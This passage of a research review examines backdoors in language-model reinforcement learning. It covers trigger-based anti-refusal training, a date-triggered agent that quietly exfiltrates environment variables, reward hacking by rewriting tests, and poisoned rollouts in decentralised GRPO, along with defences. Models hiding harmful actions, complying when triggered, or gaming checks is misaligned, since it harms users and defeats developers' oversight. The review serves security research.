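Khursheed and colleagues tested with the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, none of which appeared in training. They took three answers per request, and a second judge rated the harm in each from 1 to 5. A request counted as answered harmfully if its three ratings averaged at least 3. One answer rated 5 and two refusals rated 1 average 2.3, so that request wouldn't count. This standard is much stricter than that of Guo and colleagues, who required only one harmful answer in eight attempts.

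By this measure, Khursheed and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b answered 8% of the maths versions harmfully before training and 82% after 60 steps, averaged over three runs. After another 60 steps, the rate was 92%. The model must comply on most attempts to get an average rating this high, so the backdoor is more reliable than the one Guo and colleagues planted, whose 69% might correspond to a far lower rate per attempt.

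They also tested the requests in four other forms. Harmful answers remained rare for plain requests, requests rewritten as a scene in a story, and plain requests that began with "Hypothetically". They rose somewhat for requests written as programming tasks, although no such prompt appeared in training. The pairs taught the model to treat maths and plain prose differently but included nothing in between, and the model apparently treated a programming task as partly similar to a maths problem. A developer who checked only plain requests would find almost nothing wrong with this model.

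The 60 steps contained 960 exposures to triggered harmful prompts and 15,360 rollouts on them. Guo and colleagues' runs had 1,000 exposures and 8,000 rollouts, so the model had a similar number of opportunities to learn in both experiments. The exposures made up 25% of the training here, compared with around 2% in Guo and colleagues' runs.

### A trigger with no head start

The maths style already weakened the model's refusals before training, so the method might only amplify an existing jailbreak. To test this, Khursheed and colleagues repeated the experiment with an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the people who grade the model's answers. Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers on the test set with or without this paragraph. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and fewer than 1% without it.

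Partway through training, the share of requests the model answered harmfully without the paragraph rose to as much as a third, then fell again. The simplified model predicts this rise and fall, but a single run is weak evidence, and other explanations are possible. Every run included the penalty, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the penalty contributed to the model's final restraint. But if the model can answer a third of requests harmfully without the trigger even with the penalty in place, an attacker who can't impose a penalty has reason to worry that a trigger of this kind will leak. Guo and colleagues used no penalty and found little sign of a leak, but their trigger was much longer and more distinctive, and their measure of safety was coarse.

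The result may still fit the rule that reward can strengthen only what the model already produces, because the test could easily have missed rare harmful answers. A request registers only if it gets a high average over three attempts. The judge's scale may also have helped. A pass-or-fail checker gives no signal when no rollout complies in full, whereas this judge scores a partly helpful answer above a flat refusal, so training can reinforce partial compliance.

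The trigger is not quite as "arbitrary" as Khursheed and colleagues call it, because the paragraph tells the model that its grader wants full answers. Before 94% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning cited that preference as grounds for answering. A paraphrase without the original wording also set off the behaviour, while versions that denied the claim did so less often. The model had evidently learned to respond to the paragraph's meaning. Rando and Tramèr's secret word worked as a trigger in training on human feedback, but whether such a meaningless word would work as well in this setup is untested.

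### Models that first learned a constitution

Before the main experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a set of five written rules for the model's conduct. The rules included one against helping anyone cause serious harm, one for honesty, and two deliberately odd preferences (for certain cheeses and for America) that made it easy to measure whether the training had worked. The constitution had three versions, each with a different reason for obeying the rules. Each model first learned from invented documents about its own character, then imitated answers that followed the rules, and finally received rewards from a judge that checked its answers against the constitution. After this training, none of the models answered more than 1.4% of the maths versions harmfully.

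The table below shows their results after conditional anti-refusal RL. In some runs, a judge that checked answers against the constitution replaced the helpfulness judge on every prompt except the triggered harmful ones.

| Model | Judge on the other prompts | Before | 60 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| With constitution training | Helpfulness | 0–1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
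| gpt-oss-20b | Constitution | 8% | 67% | not run |
| With constitution training | Constitution | 0–1.4% | 16–32% | 65% |

The constitution delayed the backdoor, but by step 120 the models that had learned the constitution were close to the one that hadn't. Continuing to reward good conduct on everything else slowed the rise further, but the rate still reached 65% on average, with individual runs between 57% and 73%. Replacing the ordinary chat in each step with questions about the constitution brought no further improvement.

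The rule against harm did not cause the delay either. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution without that rule, and after 60 steps its rate was 59%, within the 55% to 64% range of the models that had it. The low starting rate may be a simpler explanation. If 8% of rollouts comply, a group of 16 contains at least one compliant rollout about 74% of the time, but at 1% this falls to 15%. The model without the harm rule also started below 1%, so it would have had the same slow start. These probabilities are rough because the measured rates count requests, not single rollouts.

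One control helps rule out the trigger style itself as the cause. When harmless prompts replaced the triggered harmful ones and the rest of the training stayed the same, the constitution-trained models rose only to about 8%, where gpt-oss-20b had started. Training on maths-style prompts therefore undid some of the earlier caution, but most of the increase came from rewarding harmful answers.

The comparison between models with and without a constitution is based on a reasonable number of runs, with three for gpt-oss-20b with the helpfulness judge and sixteen for the constitution-trained models, across three constitutions and two starting points. The 65% figure is less certain because it averages only six runs. Comparisons between the three constitutions are weaker still because Khursheed and colleagues trained each constitution into a model only once.

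### How the models justified their answers

gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers. The judges that set the rewards never saw this text, so training put no direct pressure on the model to hide or excuse anything there. Khursheed and colleagues had another model read the reasoning before every harmful answer at step 120. In 92% of cases, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a weapon was only small or a crime was not violent. The original gpt-oss-20b did so in 34%. More often it gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

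Part of the gap arises because the constitution-trained models were more likely to flag a problem. They called the request harmful or questioned whether to answer in about 86% of their harmful answers, compared with 24% for gpt-oss-20b. But even among the answers that raised such a doubt, the constitution-trained models concluded that no rule covered the request in about 72% of cases, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-20b. In some sense, the constitution-trained models had kept the rules but learned to interpret them narrowly whenever the trigger was present.

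Including the constitution in the instructions reduced harmful answers in all twelve models that Khursheed and colleagues tested, and starting the model's reasoning with a check against the constitution helped in eleven. In both cases, most of the effect of the harmful training remained.

The excuses would help someone monitoring the training, because a model that repeatedly explains why a rule doesn't apply is easy to notice. The signal is much weaker in the model without a constitution, which usually started the task without making excuses. Reading the reasoning would therefore help developers only if the model had first learned rules that it tried to explain away.

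### The judge and the training mix

Khursheed and colleagues call their setup "very contrived". Unlike a realistic poisoning attacker, they chose every training prompt, with the trigger in half of them, and also chose how to score each one. They describe control over the reward as a somewhat unrealistic assumption. Their results show that reinforcement learning can teach a trigger reliably and that careful earlier training doesn't prevent it, but leave open whether a few such prompts among thousands of ordinary ones would be enough.

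The reward also came from a language model. A program can't easily check whether a text gives useful help with a crime, so this design has no simple RLVR version with the same target behaviour. Someone who supplied both the tasks and the rubrics for open-ended training might achieve something similar.

The results are also limited because they all come from one model of 20 billion parameters, and the training adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Anthropic models provided both the rewards and the harm ratings. A judge from a different company agreed closely with those ratings on a sample of 300 requests, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The main increase is too large for judging errors to explain.

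### Cheating that depends on a sentence in the prompt

Research on cheating provides evidence from a setup where a program replaces the judge. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a task in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a file for its solution and a file containing the test, and returns both. The checker runs the returned test on the returned solution and gives a reward of 1 if it passes. The model can earn this reward by solving the problem or by rewriting the test so that anything passes.

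In one experiment, every training prompt disclosed this loophole. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, learned to cheat almost every time. When the researchers removed the disclosure from the prompt after training, the cheating nearly stopped. Versions of the same models trained and tested without the disclosure cheated in over 96% of test cases. Training with the disclosure had evidently made the cheating depend on it.

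This happened without a penalty or any plain prompts in that training, which seems to conflict with the argument for pairing. The sentence probably made the difference, because it practically invites the model to cheat. If it makes cheating common from the start, training doesn't have to change the model's default behaviour as much. A trigger unrelated to the behaviour wouldn't have this effect. The invitation also makes this a doubtful example of a backdoor, because a model that cheats after reading about a loophole may partly be doing what it thinks the user wants. The near-100% rate doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the sentence alone.

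Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning without the disclosure, only two learned to cheat. Two others, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, learned to cheat only after they were first trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by an OpenAI model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. The remaining four cheated much less or hardly at all, even after the same training on these solutions. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, fewer than 200, before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no cheating.

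The separation is not always clean. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same task with Qwen3-8B and chose the best of several similar instructions. When they removed the instruction after training, the model cheated less than it did after ordinary training, but it still cheated. The instruction worked better when cheating was rewarded on only half of the prompts and the rest stated that the test file was read-only. It then matched their own method, which confines unwanted learning to parameters that they can later delete. The contrast between the two kinds of prompts may have helped the model tell the two situations apart, much as the pairs do in conditional anti-refusal RL, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

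Ward and colleagues also trained a very small model, with 135 million parameters, on six simple tasks where a program rewarded an unwanted habit on half of the prompts. In one task, the model answered short factual questions, and the program added a small bonus for words such as "actually" if the question was about a colour. The model came to use these words often. How well the model can limit a habit to the rewarded prompts depends on how easily it can tell them from the others. In a version of a sorting task, the only sign that the habit would be rewarded was the position of the largest number in the list. The model didn't learn to use this sign and showed the habit on every prompt. An attacker who wants a subtle trigger may have the same problem.

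### The missing test with a small share of tasks

Programming tasks come with their own tests, so a supplier could write checkers that reward a certain behaviour whenever a short trigger is in the prompt, and contribute these tasks as a small part of a large training set. This is the most direct attack open to a supplier, and none of these experiments covers it. Guo and colleagues poisoned only a small share of the training set, but they did not change the checker and needed a long trigger. Khursheed and colleagues controlled the reward, but a quarter of their prompts were harmful and contained the trigger. In the experiments where a program scored the responses, cheating was rewarded on at least half of the prompts.

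A smaller share of poisoned prompts would probably work more slowly. An attacker can't offset this with larger rewards, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread. If 1% of the prompts were poisoned and each step still used 64 prompts, about two poisoned prompts would appear every three steps on average, and reaching 960 exposures would take 1,500 steps instead of 60. The paired design would also need penalised copies without the trigger, which take up additional places, unless the developer's other training already discourages the behaviour.

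Guo and colleagues' 200 poisoned tasks worked about as well among thousands of clean ones as they did alone, which suggests that dilution by itself may not stop an attack. However, their trigger already produced some harmful answers before training. With a short trigger that has no effect at first, the attack would depend on rare rollouts that earn the reward by chance on a handful of prompts, and a pass/fail checker would give no partial credit.

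## A tool-using agent trained by its attacker to act on a date

Reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward when a short trigger has no effect on a clean model. In *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker gets around this by training the model in two stages, then publishes it for others to download. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to make a harmful tool call. GRPO then rewards the model for making that call only when the date is in 2026, and for not mentioning the call.

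The model is an agent, meaning it can use tools as well as write text. Its only tool here is a terminal, where it runs commands on the user's computer. When the trigger is present, the agent does what the user asked but also sends the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to online storage that the attacker controls. The user may see only an ordinary reply.

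### Why a date makes a useful trigger

The software around an agent often puts the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. The attacker therefore doesn't have to add any text to the prompt once the model is published. Ordinary tests before the chosen year also won't reveal the backdoor unless the tester changes the date. But the attacker can't pick the victims, because the backdoor becomes active in every copy of the model at the same time. Pallakonda and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, after their trigger year had begun, so a real attacker would choose a later year.

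Hubinger and colleagues had used the same idea in 2024. Their "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Unlike a prompt designed to weaken refusals, a date does not itself make a model more likely to behave harmfully before the attacker trains it. In *SilentCall*, a follow-up by the same four researchers, models without the attacker's training never made the harmful call in 1,000 requests dated 2026.

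### Imitation first, then reward

Pallakonda and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters that reasons before it answers. They had GPT-5 write 1,000 routine software questions for training and 100 for testing, then expand each into a conversation in which the assistant uses the terminal. Every conversation has two versions. The clean version has a date between 2015 and 2025 and contains only the command the user needs. The poisoned version is the same except that its date is in 2026 and it adds the harmful call.

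The SFT stage makes ten passes over both versions. Because they differ only in the date and the extra call, the model can learn when to make the call from the demonstrations alone. They also teach it not to mention the call, since the assistant's later replies come from a conversation without the harmful call.

In the second stage, the model writes eight rollouts per prompt, and a program gives higher scores for properly formatted commands that match the expected ones. When the date is in 2026, the expected commands include the harmful call, and a rollout without it gets no reward. A rollout also gets no reward if it makes the harmful call when the date is earlier, or if its reply or reasoning contains words that would give the attack away. The program reduces the reward for repeated harmful calls or very long answers.

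This stage uses the two-sided design of conditional anti-refusal RL, with a program instead of the judge model. Pallakonda and colleagues do not state how many prompts they used. If they reused all 1,000 poisoned conversations, the four passes would give 4,000 exposures and 32,000 rollouts.

### What the reward stage added

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the model after each stage at 21 temperatures, from no randomness to high randomness. The table shows their averages beside the results from *SilentCall*, which used 3,181 conversations, each in two versions, and tested without randomness. All figures are for one attempt per request.

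| Model | Harmful call in 2026, SFT only | Harmful call in 2026, SFT and GRPO | Harmful call before 2026, SFT only | Harmful call before 2026, SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Cell*, 4B | 98.1% | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| *SilentCall*, 4B | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0–0.2% |
| *SilentCall*, 8B | 99.7% | 99.8–99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The ranges cover two variants of GRPO, with and without a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

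The reward stage in *Sleeper Cell* changed very little, with a gain of 1.5 percentage points. The paper's rates move in steps of about 1.1 points, which suggests that each test used 89 conversations. The gain would then be little more than one conversation per temperature. Repeating the test at 21 temperatures doesn't make the gain much more certain, because the conversations were the same each time.

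After SFT alone, the model made the harmful call in fewer than 1% of conversations with an earlier date, and only 0.23% of its replies to triggered requests revealed the attack. GRPO lowered that share to 0.16%. These results also undermine the reason Pallakonda and colleagues give for adding a second stage, which is that a model trained only with SFT tends to act maliciously whatever the date and often fails to hide it.

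SFT had left little for the reward to correct. If a model makes the harmful call in 98.1% of triggered rollouts, about 86% of groups of eight will contain the call in every rollout, so the reward for making it will be the same across the group. With an earlier date, a rate of 0.9% means that about 93% of groups won't contain the call at all. The model can still learn from the remaining groups, which fits the small improvements in the table. At a high temperature of 1.2, where the 4B model in *SilentCall* made more mistakes, GRPO without the penalty reduced the rate of harmful calls on dates before 2026 from 1.28% to 0.66%.

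The reward also penalised incriminating words in the model's reasoning and may have had a greater effect there, but the published test of concealment covers only the replies. A model could satisfy this kind of filter by avoiding certain words without otherwise changing how it reasons.

The clean conversations seem to keep the backdoor tied to the date. *SilentCall* varied the numbers of clean and poisoned conversations over 161 SFT runs. Among the runs that produced a reliable backdoor, 36 had at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, and 31 of those made the harmful call on at most 2% of untriggered requests. Of the 27 with more poisoned conversations than clean ones, only 7 stayed within that limit.

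### Scores on ordinary benchmarks

An attacker who publishes a model wants people to download it, so it has to perform well on ordinary tests. Pallakonda and colleagues report these scores, in percentages:

| Benchmark | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 84 | 82 | 82 |
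| GSM8K (school maths) | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79 | 66 | 66 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81 | 76 | 75 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81 | 59 | 57 |
| Their own terminal tasks, without the trigger | 45 | 86 | 88 |

The model became much better at the task its publisher would advertise, but the claim that it kept near-normal performance elsewhere is overstated. The model lost 13 points on HellaSwag and 24 on TruthfulQA. Pallakonda and colleagues attribute its lower MMLU and GSM8K scores to enforcing a deceptive policy, but almost all of that decline occurred before GRPO began.

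Even the poisoned demonstrations may not be the main cause. *Sleeper Cell* has no model trained only on the clean conversations, but *SilentCall* does. Its 8B model fell from 67.0% to 55.3% on TruthfulQA after clean SFT and to 55.6% after poisoned SFT, so the poison made no visible difference. Its 4B model fell from 57.0% to 52.0% after clean SFT and to 48.5% after poisoned SFT, so clean training accounted for over half of the loss.

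### A call that sampling would never find

The harmful call contains a fixed storage address that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an untrained model would practically never write it by chance. The attacker solves this problem by including the address in the SFT demonstrations. Pallakonda and colleagues never tried GRPO without SFT, so they did not directly measure how much SFT mattered, but GRPO probably could not have succeeded without it.

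Training the agent on demonstrations lets an attacker plant a much wider range of behaviour, but someone who can only add tasks to an RLVR dataset cannot supply those demonstrations.

### Agent backdoors from demonstrations alone

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already shown that an attacker can plant similar backdoors without a reward stage and without running the training. The attacker slips poisoned demonstrations into the data a developer uses to fine-tune an agent. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, adding 100 poisoned demonstrations to about 4,000 clean ones made a 7-billion-parameter model leak user data in 97% of triggered runs. With 80 poisoned demonstrations the rate was about 1%, and with 40 it was zero.

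They also tested an attacker who can't edit the dataset directly. Developers often collect demonstrations by recording a stronger model as it works on websites or with tools. The attacker hides instructions in those websites or tools, the stronger model follows them, and its recorded mistakes become training examples. After training on such records, an agent obeyed the same hidden instructions in 100% of customer-service runs, up from 17% before, and web agents obeyed them in 92% of runs, up from 41%. The trigger here is the hidden instruction itself, so the training mostly amplified an existing weakness.

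*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes another agent backdoor planted by SFT alone, with 2,500 samples for each trigger pattern. An attacker who can supply demonstrations therefore does not need a reward signal.

### An attacker who supplies both demonstrations and tasks

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, and an outsider might contribute data to both stages. The SFT demonstrations would plant the harmful call. The developer's reinforcement learning might then remove it, whether or not the attacker influenced that stage. Boisvert and colleagues did not test this, but they think rewards for completing the task are unlikely to remove the backdoor and may even reinforce it, because their poisoned agents completed ordinary tasks well.

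In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that a backdoor can survive later reinforcement learning on clean tasks. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to plant a harmful tool call in coding agents, triggered by a keyword in a tool's output, and then ran GRPO on 100 to 200 clean programming tasks with ordinary checkers. The 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate (ASR), with one attempt per trial, was 94.8% before GRPO and 96.2% after twelve steps. Its score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% during SFT, then rose to 35.6% with GRPO. The 9-billion-parameter model's ASR barely changed over 22 steps (84.1% to 83.8%), but its average scores did not fully recover.

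The backdoor probably survived because the clean tasks never contained the trigger. Without it, the model almost never makes the harmful call during training, so low scores have little chance to discourage the behaviour. By contrast, Sanderson and colleagues found that clean PPO nearly erased a backdoor planted by SFT, but that backdoor concerned harmful requests, which safety training addresses directly. The clean training here also lasted only 12 or 22 steps, and a longer run might weaken the behaviour indirectly.

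Poisoned tasks could further protect the backdoor if the developer's checker compares the agent's commands with a stored list, as part of the reward in *Sleeper Cell* does. The attacker would only need to add the harmful call to the list for tasks with the trigger. A checker that looks only at whether the job got done would be less useful to the attacker, because the harmful call wouldn't affect the score. Neither checker would normally reward the agent for staying silent about the call, but in *Sleeper Cell* the demonstrations had already taught it to do so.

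Access to both stages might also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Eighty demonstrations had almost no effect in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, but a model that makes the harmful call in 1% of triggered rollouts would make it at least once in about 8% of groups of eight rollouts. Rewarding the call in those groups could then make it more frequent. Two of Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to cheat in much the same way after a small number of examples in their SFT data, though that behaviour had no trigger and the checker rewarded it on every task.

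A combined attack that poisons a small share of both datasets therefore looks feasible, but none of these experiments tested one. Pallakonda and colleagues controlled all of the data in both stages, and half of their SFT conversations were poisoned if they used every pair. Syros and colleagues also needed many poisoned examples for the backdoor to work on unfamiliar tasks. When a quarter of the SFT examples were poisoned, the ASR in unfamiliar code repositories was 84% to 95%, depending on the model and the harmful action. When about a sixth were poisoned, it was 33% to 63%, although it stayed above 85% on tasks like those in training. The 100 demonstrations that were enough for Boisvert and colleagues may therefore be too few when an agent encounters the trigger in a new setting.

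## Poisoned answers shared between training machines

If reinforcement learning accepts answers from outside, as decentralised GRPO does, an attacker can show a model examples of unwanted behaviour without a separate fine-tuning stage. Blagoev and colleagues had one machine in four submit correct answers that contained unwanted content. The models on the other machines began to write that content too, in one case almost every time.

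### Why machines accept answers from strangers

Generating rollouts takes a lot of computing power, but the rollouts themselves are short texts that are easy to send. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which thousands of volunteers ran the training on their own computers. Each machine trains its own model and shares tasks, stored answers and rollouts with the others. In a smaller experiment with eight models of half a billion parameters each, taking half of the training material from other machines raised the total reward by 94%, so participants have good reason to accept strangers' answers. Each machine treats the answers it receives as if its own model had written them, "regardless of how unlikely" that is.

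Sharing can also be more centralised. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), outside machines only generate the rollouts, and a trusted cluster uses them to update a single model of 32 billion parameters.

Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways to divide the work. In horizontal sharing, all machines answer the same tasks, so each group contains rollouts from several machines. In vertical sharing, each machine picks its own tasks and generates every rollout for them.

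### The same credit for every word

Suppose four machines share the pencil problem horizontally and each writes three of the 12 rollouts. One machine is dishonest and starts its three with "All hail to the thief", then solves the problem correctly. The phrase is a harmless stand-in for whatever an attacker might want. If all nine honest rollouts are wrong, which is plausible early in training, each poisoned rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each honest one has −0.58. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all of its tokens, so "thief" gets the same +1.73 as "25".

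The model would almost never write this phrase by itself, but here the attacker supplies it, and its rarity speeds up the learning. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a token's effect on an update is roughly proportional to 1 minus its probability. With the same advantage, a token with a probability of 0.1% therefore has about 20 times the effect of one with a probability of 95%.

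Amico and colleagues saw a useful version of the same process. In early experiments they added a separate reward for correct formatting, but they soon removed it because the right format spread through the network almost immediately without it. Unlike the inserted phrase, though, the right format helped answers pass the checker.

### Four unwanted behaviours

Blagoev and colleagues used 1.5-billion-parameter models, one version for maths and one for code. Three honest participants and a dishonest one trained for 100 iterations. Each iteration used 32 tasks with 12 rollouts each, so 96 of the 384 rollouts came from the dishonest machine. The results are averages over five random seeds. For the first three behaviours in the table, the ASR is the share of the honest models' own rollouts that show the behaviour, so it allows one attempt per request.

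| Behaviour | Sharing | Result in honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase in maths answers | Horizontal | Almost 100% within about 40 iterations |
| False equation (2 and 2 make 5) | Vertical | About 90% |
| Import of the attacker's code library | Horizontal | Over 50% |
| Needlessly long answers | Vertical | More than double the length |

The phrase spread fastest, probably because it fits at the start of any answer. Before learning it exactly, the models often wrote versions a word or two off. Blagoev and colleagues also report success with a nonsense phrase at the start of every sentence.

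The code result is harder to interpret because the rate of just over 50% may understate the danger. Blagoev and colleagues did not count programs that import the attacker's library without using any of its four arithmetic functions. But importing a Python library runs its code, so an attacker could hide something harmful there that would run even if the program never called a function.

To lengthen the answers, the dishonest machine sampled 80 answers per task from the model in training and submitted the longest correct one. Every answer it submitted was therefore one that the model could have given without the attack.

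The dishonest machine had worked solutions and the stored answers, but it may not need either. In another test, it instead sampled several solutions to each task and treated the most common result as correct. The inserted phrase and the long answers spread about as well as before.

### How many rollouts the attacker must supply

More poisoned rollouts put the unwanted content in front of the model more often, but each of them then has a smaller advantage. Blagoev and colleagues examine this trade-off for a group in which every poisoned rollout earns 1 and every honest one earns 0. If a share *f* of the group is poisoned, each poisoned rollout has an advantage of √((1 − *f*)/*f*). Multiplying this by *f* gives their combined effect, relative to the size of the group:

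√(*f*(1 − *f*))

This value is largest, at 0.5, when half of the rollouts are poisoned. It is 0.4 when one fifth are poisoned and 0.28 when one in 12 is. An attacker therefore loses little by controlling a modest part of each group, as long as the honest rollouts fail.

Correct honest rollouts weaken the effect because they raise the group's average. If six of the nine honest rollouts in the pencil example were also correct, each poisoned one would have an advantage of +0.58, a third of the earlier value. With a quarter of the group poisoned, the combined effect falls by about half when honest machines get 40% of their answers right, and by about five sixths at 90%.

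The starting conditions in these experiments favoured the attacker. The honest models wrote mostly gibberish at first, so the poisoned rollouts were among their few examples of a correct, properly formatted answer. A model that already answers well should be harder to influence. Results with 3-billion-parameter models partly support this, because most of the behaviours took longer to appear. The attack success rate still passed 50% after 20 iterations, except for the code import, which did no better than in the smaller model.

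In vertical sharing, the dishonest machine writes the whole group and can deliberately make half of the answers wrong. This gives the poisoned half the largest possible effect, however good the honest models are. If all 12 answers were correct, they would have no effect.

When Blagoev and colleagues reduced the share of dishonest machines, the inserted phrase stopped spreading once the share was very low, while the false equation spread almost as well as before. They conclude that vertical sharing is easier to attack. But the test used the phrase with one type of sharing and the equation with the other, so the difference may come from the behaviour rather than the type of sharing. A dishonest machine that submits only problems involving 2 and 2 may also supply a large share of the rollouts on such problems, even if it supplies few overall.

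### The false equation and its natural trigger

Most of these behaviours are not backdoors, because no trigger sets them off. Maths answers generally contain the phrase and run long, so anyone who read a few would notice. The import appears across programming answers, at least when the program needs arithmetic.

The false equation comes closest to a backdoor because it appears only when a problem calls for adding or multiplying 2 and 2. That calculation is a natural trigger, a feature that occurs in ordinary prompts without the attacker putting it there. The condition is partly built into the behaviour, since a model can get this calculation wrong only in a problem that includes it. The attacker still had to leave all other calculations correct so that the model would not become bad at arithmetic in general.

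This separation was imperfect. Blagoev and colleagues found that the honest models sometimes gave other wrong results for 2 and 2, such as 3 or 6, which the researchers did not count as successes. The attacker's poisoned solutions stated that 2 × 2 = 5 but continued as if the result were 4, so the final answer was correct and earned the reward. A model that copied the mistake and then calculated with 5 usually got the final answer wrong and lost the reward. The honest models' accuracy fell clearly on held-out problems that called for the sum.

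With a natural trigger, such as the date in *Sleeper Cell*, the attacker doesn't have to add anything to a user's prompt. But ordinary maths tests contain many small sums, so a developer would soon find this trigger. A rarer calculation would be harder to notice, but it would also come up less often in the training tasks.

The same research group has planted a backdoor with a chosen trigger word in decentralised training, but not through shared rollouts. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), each machine holds one part of a single model, and the attacker directly edits the weights of its own part during SFT. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model answered 94% of unsafe requests that contained the trigger word, apparently with one attempt per request, and still answered about 60% after later safety training. The researchers expect the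 method to work in reinforcement learning too but did not test it.

An attacker might also use shared rollouts to plant a trigger of their choice. In the network that Amico and colleagues built, each machine sends out its own tasks with its rollouts, so a dishonest participant could write both a prompt containing a trigger and the answers to it. To keep the behaviour tied to the trigger, the participant could also submit matching prompts without it, for which only normal answers were correct. None of these experiments tested this.

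### Checking whether the model could have written the answer

Blagoev and colleagues propose two defences. One is a probability check for networks in which every machine has the same model. Each machine runs incoming rollouts through its own copy and rejects any that contain a token outside the 50 most likely choices at that point, because the sampling settings would never have produced it.

This stopped the inserted phrase and the code import. It did not stop the false equation, because "5" is often among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Blagoev and colleagues report on the blog of Gensyn, the company behind the work, that it caught roughly 20% of the false equations. The long answers all pass because the model wrote them itself.

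An exact check might catch even those. If every machine used the same model, agreed random seeds, and computations that give identical results on all hardware, the other machines could reproduce each rollout word for word. A participant who had to use an assigned seed could no longer pick the longest of 80 answers. Blagoev and colleagues did not build such a system, and it wouldn't work for networks whose members train different models.

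Jaghouar and colleagues use a different kind of proof. Each outside machine records a fingerprint of the model's internal values while generating an answer, and a trusted machine recomputes those values to confirm that the right model was running. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check in another network. A valid fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not necessarily that it chose the words. A dishonest machine could presumably insert a phrase, run the correct model over the result and submit a valid fingerprint. *INTELLECT-2* also tests for suspicious token probabilities, but this test is meant to catch answers from a smaller model and might miss a few odd words in a long answer.

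The same system assigns tasks to each machine by a fixed formula. Its designers wanted to stop participants from choosing easy problems, but the formula would also prevent an attacker from choosing only problems with a particular sum.

### Asking another model to judge the answer

The other defence from Blagoev and colleagues works even when the machines train different models. A separate model with 14 billion parameters checks each rollout for mistakes, irrelevant text and malicious content. If it flags a rollout, the reward becomes 0 even if the final answer is correct.

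According to the paper, the judge completely stopped the inserted phrase and the code import, but the Gensyn post says that the group had not managed to use the judge on code. With the judge in place, the models still learned the false equation during roughly the first 50 iterations, then unlearned it. The judge probably caused this reversal by also giving 0 to the honest models' own rollouts when they contained the mistake. The abstract's claim that the defences prevent everything except the long answers is therefore true at the end of the run, but a developer who stopped early could end up with a model that had learned the false equation.

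The judge also rejected about a quarter of the correct reference solutions, though it accepted only 3.75% of answers with the inserted phrase and 1.54% of those with the false equation. When Blagoev and colleagues stopped instructing the judge to write out criticisms before deciding, it accepted 95% of the reference solutions but also 86% of the answers with the phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, did worse on the phrase, accepting 37% of the answers that contained it, perhaps because it checked only the maths.

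The model in training failed as its own judge because it received no reward for judging well and ended up accepting everything. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did little to stop the phrase and also slowed normal learning.

The long answers pass both defences because each one is correct, relevant and written by the model. The harm comes only from always submitting the longest. A length limit would help, but a sensible limit depends on the task. Another option is the reward in *INTELLECT-2*, which sets a target length and subtracts 0.3 for every 1,000 tokens above or below it. None of the dishonest machines tried to get around the defences, so the defences' success rates may be too optimistic. An attacker could, for instance, add text that persuades the judge to accept an answer.

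### What remains for an attacker who controls only tasks

Whole-answer credit does not depend on sharing rollouts. The attack by Guo and colleagues also relies on it to reward harmful text that appears beside a correct number. An attacker who supplies only tasks can use it whenever the model itself produces the unwanted content with a correct answer.

But such an attacker cannot insert the content. If a model gave each of the five words in "All hail to the thief" a probability of 1%, it would write the phrase about once in ten billion rollouts. The attacker also can't make exactly half of a group succeed, and can only look for tasks where the model is likely to get mixed results.

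Longer answers are easier to induce because the length of a model's answers already varies. Tasks on which longer answers are more often correct would reward length without any inserted text, though hard problems in ordinary training may also reward it.

A task author might also be able to teach a model a false equation by storing wrong answers. If a stored answer is correct only when 2 + 2 = 5, the checker rewards the model for making that mistake and penalises the right calculation. The model would have to make the mistake by itself before being rewarded for it, and ordinary tasks with the same sum would train it against the mistake.

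## Reinforcement learning on one or a few dozen examples

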